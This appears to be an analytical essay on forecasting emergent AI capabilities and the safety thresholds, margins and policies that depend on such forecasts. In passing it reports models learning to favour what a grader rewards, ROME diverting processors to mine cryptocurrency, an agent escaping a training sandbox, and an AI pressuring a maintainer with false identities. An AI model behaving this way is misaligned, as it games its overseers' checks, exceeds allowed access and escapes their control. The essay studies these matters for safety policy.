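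A simple model from evolutionary biology shows the basic effect. Suppose that a share x of a model's attempts have some trait, and that those attempts earn Δ more reward on average. If training multiplies the odds of the trait at a constant rate, then

x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) · e^(ηΔt)

where η sets the speed of learning and x₀ is the initial share. A trait that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes as long to reach 1% as it then takes to go from 1% to 50%. Someone who checked 100 attempts at a time would probably see nothing for most of the first half, even though the trait was spreading at the same rate throughout.

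The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, explains the idea with a toy model. A trick that works in only one environment gets stronger only when the model practises there, while a general strategy can get stronger in every environment. In the simulations, even a very rare reward-seeking strategy became dominant if there were enough different environments.

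The post calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help attempts that also reason about the grader. A commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour broadly useful skills, not only reward-seeking, which would fit the surprising range of things the general models of 2026 could do.

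The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught copies of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers another. Copies from later in reinforcement learning more often chose what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform, in which case both results could fit the theory. But the theory would make a risky prediction only if it specified, before the test, how varied a given model's training must be for the effect to appear.

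Training can select among ways of solving a problem, as well as among propensities such as reward-seeking. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to choose different strategies from its pretraining data for different kinds of problem. In some experiments, this contributed more to the model's gains than improving any one strategy did. A forecaster could therefore look for rare but effective strategies in the base model's attempts and estimate which ones training will make common.

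Developers may also be able to extrapolate changes in the parameters themselves. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026) split the parameter changes from reinforcement learning into components. The largest component alone recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning, and it changed almost linearly during training. In tests on 13 models, the researchers estimated the final change from an early part of the run and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance.

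With this method, a developer could build an approximation of the finished model early and test it for skills that nobody was aiming for. This would forecast the whole model, so the developer would not need to choose a skill in advance. But the reported figures are for reasoning performance, and a rare skill might depend on the small components that the approximation leaves out.

### What counts as a skill

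None of these theories specifies which real abilities correspond to its units, and a forecast can depend heavily on this. Published exploits are a tiny share of the text on the internet, so if exploit writing is a single unit, an AI would learn it very late. But if it consists of reading code, tracking what is in memory and planning several steps ahead, most of its parts also help with much more common text. Under the quantization model, the skill would then appear when the AI learns the last necessary part, which could be much earlier.

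Michaud and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why scores improve suddenly on some benchmarks and gradually on others. A task's score jumps if the quanta it needs are close together in the order of learning, and climbs slowly if they are spread out. This explanation is plausible after the fact, but without an independent way to find the quanta, it can fit almost any curve.

Krakauer and colleagues instead question whether these theories describe emergence at all. Berti and colleagues summarise their argument as a distinction between systems in which complex behaviour arises from simple parts following local rules, such as a fluid, and systems that have absorbed complexity from outside. A language model is the second kind, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Impressive behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its internal structure has reorganised, since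 the model may be blending material from its training data.

Berti and colleagues give three checks for a compact internal mechanism: whether the mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing it changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows it can ignore the individual parameters. Clock addition nearly passes all three. The groups of tokens from Pythia don't come close, because they show which predictions seem to belong together but not how the model makes them.

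A forecast can be accurate without passing these checks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming scores without knowing how any model writes programs. Knowing the mechanism would help most when conditions change, for example when a developer switches to a new kind of training and the old trend may no longer apply.

Some theories define emergence without referring to skills, so they don't need to identify them. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines intelligence as emergent if a model's performance approaches a definite limit as data, parameters and training steps grow without bound. It proves conditions for this that depend on how much each layer of the network can stretch the distance between two inputs, and concludes that designs like GPT-2's meet them but designs like GPT-1's don't. That could help developers choose an architecture. But all eight GPT-3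 models shared GPT-2's basic design, and only the largest was good at three-digit addition, so developers can't use the theory to predict when a skill will appear.

### Can people predict a more capable agent?

A more general argument is that prediction must fail once AI becomes more capable than people. It goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people could not foresee events after the creation of superhuman intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, presents it as a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could predict every decision of an agent smarter than any human. The person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the agent, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is smarter.

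The proof concerns predicting every decision an agent makes, so it doesn't rule out predicting some of them. A beginner can often tell that a chess grandmaster will recapture a queen. Someone can also learn what an agent will do by running a copy of it in the same situation, even if they couldn't have worked out the move themselves. Testers do roughly this whenever they try out a model before release.

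More importantly, predicting how well an agent will do is different from predicting what it will do. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated d points higher than an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Someone who knows the two ratings can therefore forecast the result of a long match without being able to predict the stronger player's moves. Forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons work in the same way. They require no knowledge of the code an agent will write, only a measure of its ability and a measure of how hard the tasks are.

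A rating helps only if people already know which game the agent will play, though, and nobody had thought of box riding before an agent did it. Vinge's argument is strongest for new strategies of this kind, because a more capable agent can search through more of them than people can. Even so, the surprising skills found so far were mostly easy to understand afterwards.

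## Safety thresholds that depend on forecasts

Several AI companies have safety policies that work only if the company can roughly predict what its next model will be able to do. Such a policy names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have ready before a model reaches it. The company tests its models at intervals. Because models improve between tests, it sets a warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two is called the safety margin.

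In its first policy of this kind, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a test should give warning in time, but only if someone can estimate roughly how much compute the dangerous skill takes. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since.

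### How growth can outrun a margin

Suppose a company decides that an agent becomes dangerous once its time horizon reaches 32 hours. The company tests every six months and adds safeguards if it measures 16 hours or more, which gives it a twofold margin. In the worst case, a model scores just under 16 hours and the company waits six months to test again. The horizon by then depends on the doubling time and on whether a new model has jumped ahead of the trend. The table uses METR's original doubling time and its November 2026 figure. It assumes a jump of seven months, which is how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's cyber index.

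| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 29 hours | 51 hours |
| Steady growth plus a seven-month jump | 58 hours | about 200 hours |

The margin is wide enough in only one of the four cases. In general, a margin of a factor m lasts

d · log₂(m) − j months

where d is the doubling time and j is the size of the jump in months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months if growth is steady. If the next model is seven months ahead of the trend, the same margin lasts less than a week.

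A company has to forecast the pace of progress to choose a margin, and that pace has changed several times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A margin meant to last six months on the earlier trend would have lasted about three. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure still implies tenfold growth a year.

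The margin also has to be large enough to cover errors in the test. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would not have set off the alarm in this example, but the top of the 95% interval was 66 hours, twice the dangerous level.

### Skills without a threshold

Companies choose thresholds by imagining how AI could cause a disaster, so they test for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Adding a safety margin to these thresholds doesn't help with skills they don't cover. Nobody had a threshold for using false identities to pressure a software maintainer, which is harmful, or for harmless skills such as painting with a robot arm.

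Skills tend to improve together, so a big rise in general ability is a reason to look for new ones. This makes a limit on general ability attractive, because nobody has to name the dangerous skill to set one. But such a limit gives no information about which skills to look for.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and it applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had warned only that it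 "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the declaration, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the declaration concerns where the company's research is heading.

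In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended more leading indicators and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. METR still agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside the report.

The August risk report led to a sharper disagreement. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested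 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's criticism is fair, because nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up in Anthropic's capability index ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With errors of that size, a company that wanted at most a one-in-20 chance of already being past 2 would have to act when it measured about 1.5. The index also reflects every cause of faster progress, while the threshold concerns only AI's contribution, which is even harder to measure.

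A company that acts on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November, doesn't have to wait for a measurement that may come too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because much of the evidence is confidential. A company under commercial pressure could use the same discretion to forecast that a threshold is still far off.

### The dispute over perplexity

Later that month, OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't depend on a list of skills. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, measured after pretraining, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Under his plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

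On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is harsh for an opening proposal but fair in that nobody can break a limit that has no number.

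The best argument for basing a safety threshold on loss is that developers can forecast loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company could therefore estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the threshold.

Translating loss into skills is much harder. Pachocki published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, replying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which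 point on this scale. Earlier researchers did forecast some skills from loss, but only as scores on tests they had already chosen. Pachocki's range forecasts when new capabilities will appear without specifying what they will be.

Even a limit set at a known loss would need a margin. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.02 would last about 11 months at the old pace and about seven weeks at the new one. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.

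Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind his main objection, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

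| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Even before post-training, models with the same loss can differ in accuracy, and reinforcement learning then adds a much larger difference that loss doesn't reflect at all.

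A company could game a threshold based on loss per token simply by changing how its model splits text into tokens. If its tokens are 10% longer on average than another company's, its loss per token will be about 10% higher for equally good predictions, for example 0.88 instead of 0.80. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring loss per byte would remove this problem, but companies would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

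The incentive problem Kaplan raises is harder to fix. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that under a cap on pretraining, companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods. The cap would then restrict the most predictable part of training and shift effort to a less predictable part.

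These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose quite that. Loss also seems to be a better guide in some periods than in others. OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning models made great progress. The figures then fell quickly in 2026.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after post-training, tests of how well models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but a company can take them only once it has the model, and forecasts of scores after post-training are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. A company could use predicted loss to decide whether a training run may start, and the later tests to decide how anyone may use the resulting model.

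### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires some forecasting. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers can forecast this easily because they plan their compute, but compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than 40 times the compute Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

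The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code also asks for lighter tests at set points during development, and for a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability and for tests that understate what a model can do.

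One would need dated estimates like these to judge whether a developer foresaw a skill. But the Code doesn't require the estimates to be accurate or narrow, so a range as wide as Apollo Research's for RE-Bench, from 2025 to 2033, could satisfy it. The Code also lets companies keep the full document from the public. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and argues that governments or auditors should turn companies' policies into mandatory safety requirements for continued development.

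### Alternatives to forecasting

A company can also assume that its forecasts will fail and try to find new skills before they do much damage. One way is staged access, which means giving a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Real users try things that testers don't, and the company can withdraw the model while few people have it.

A trial with a small group of trusted users can easily miss a dangerous skill that few people would find. If one user in 10,000 would find it, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while in a release to a million people, about 100 would find it. Trusted users may also be less likely to try harmful things than the people a company is worried about.

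Staged access doesn't cover use inside the company either, which matters most if the danger is AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced models for that research. The pause would help only if testers found the problem before it ended.

Testing during training catches some problems sooner. A developer saves copies of the model throughout the run, tests each one, and stops if a skill appears, so it only has to predict what the next copy will be able to do. But the results soon go out of date, as they did for the early version of Mythos Preview. Each copy also needs careful elicitation, which is expensive, and a copy from before post-training may fail at tasks the finished agent can do.

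Harm can also occur during training. ROME was still in training when it diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The pause didn't depend on a forecast of the escape, but it came only afterward.

AI companies could also publish regular measurements of their internal AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams so they can verify the figures. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants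 the law to require such access, along with risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

Embedded evaluators could notice changes that no threshold covers and compare a company's private estimates with its public ones, as METR did with the August report. They would still miss a skill that nobody inside the company had tried to use. The public would learn only what the company allowed the evaluators to publish, unless the law let them publish without the company's permission.
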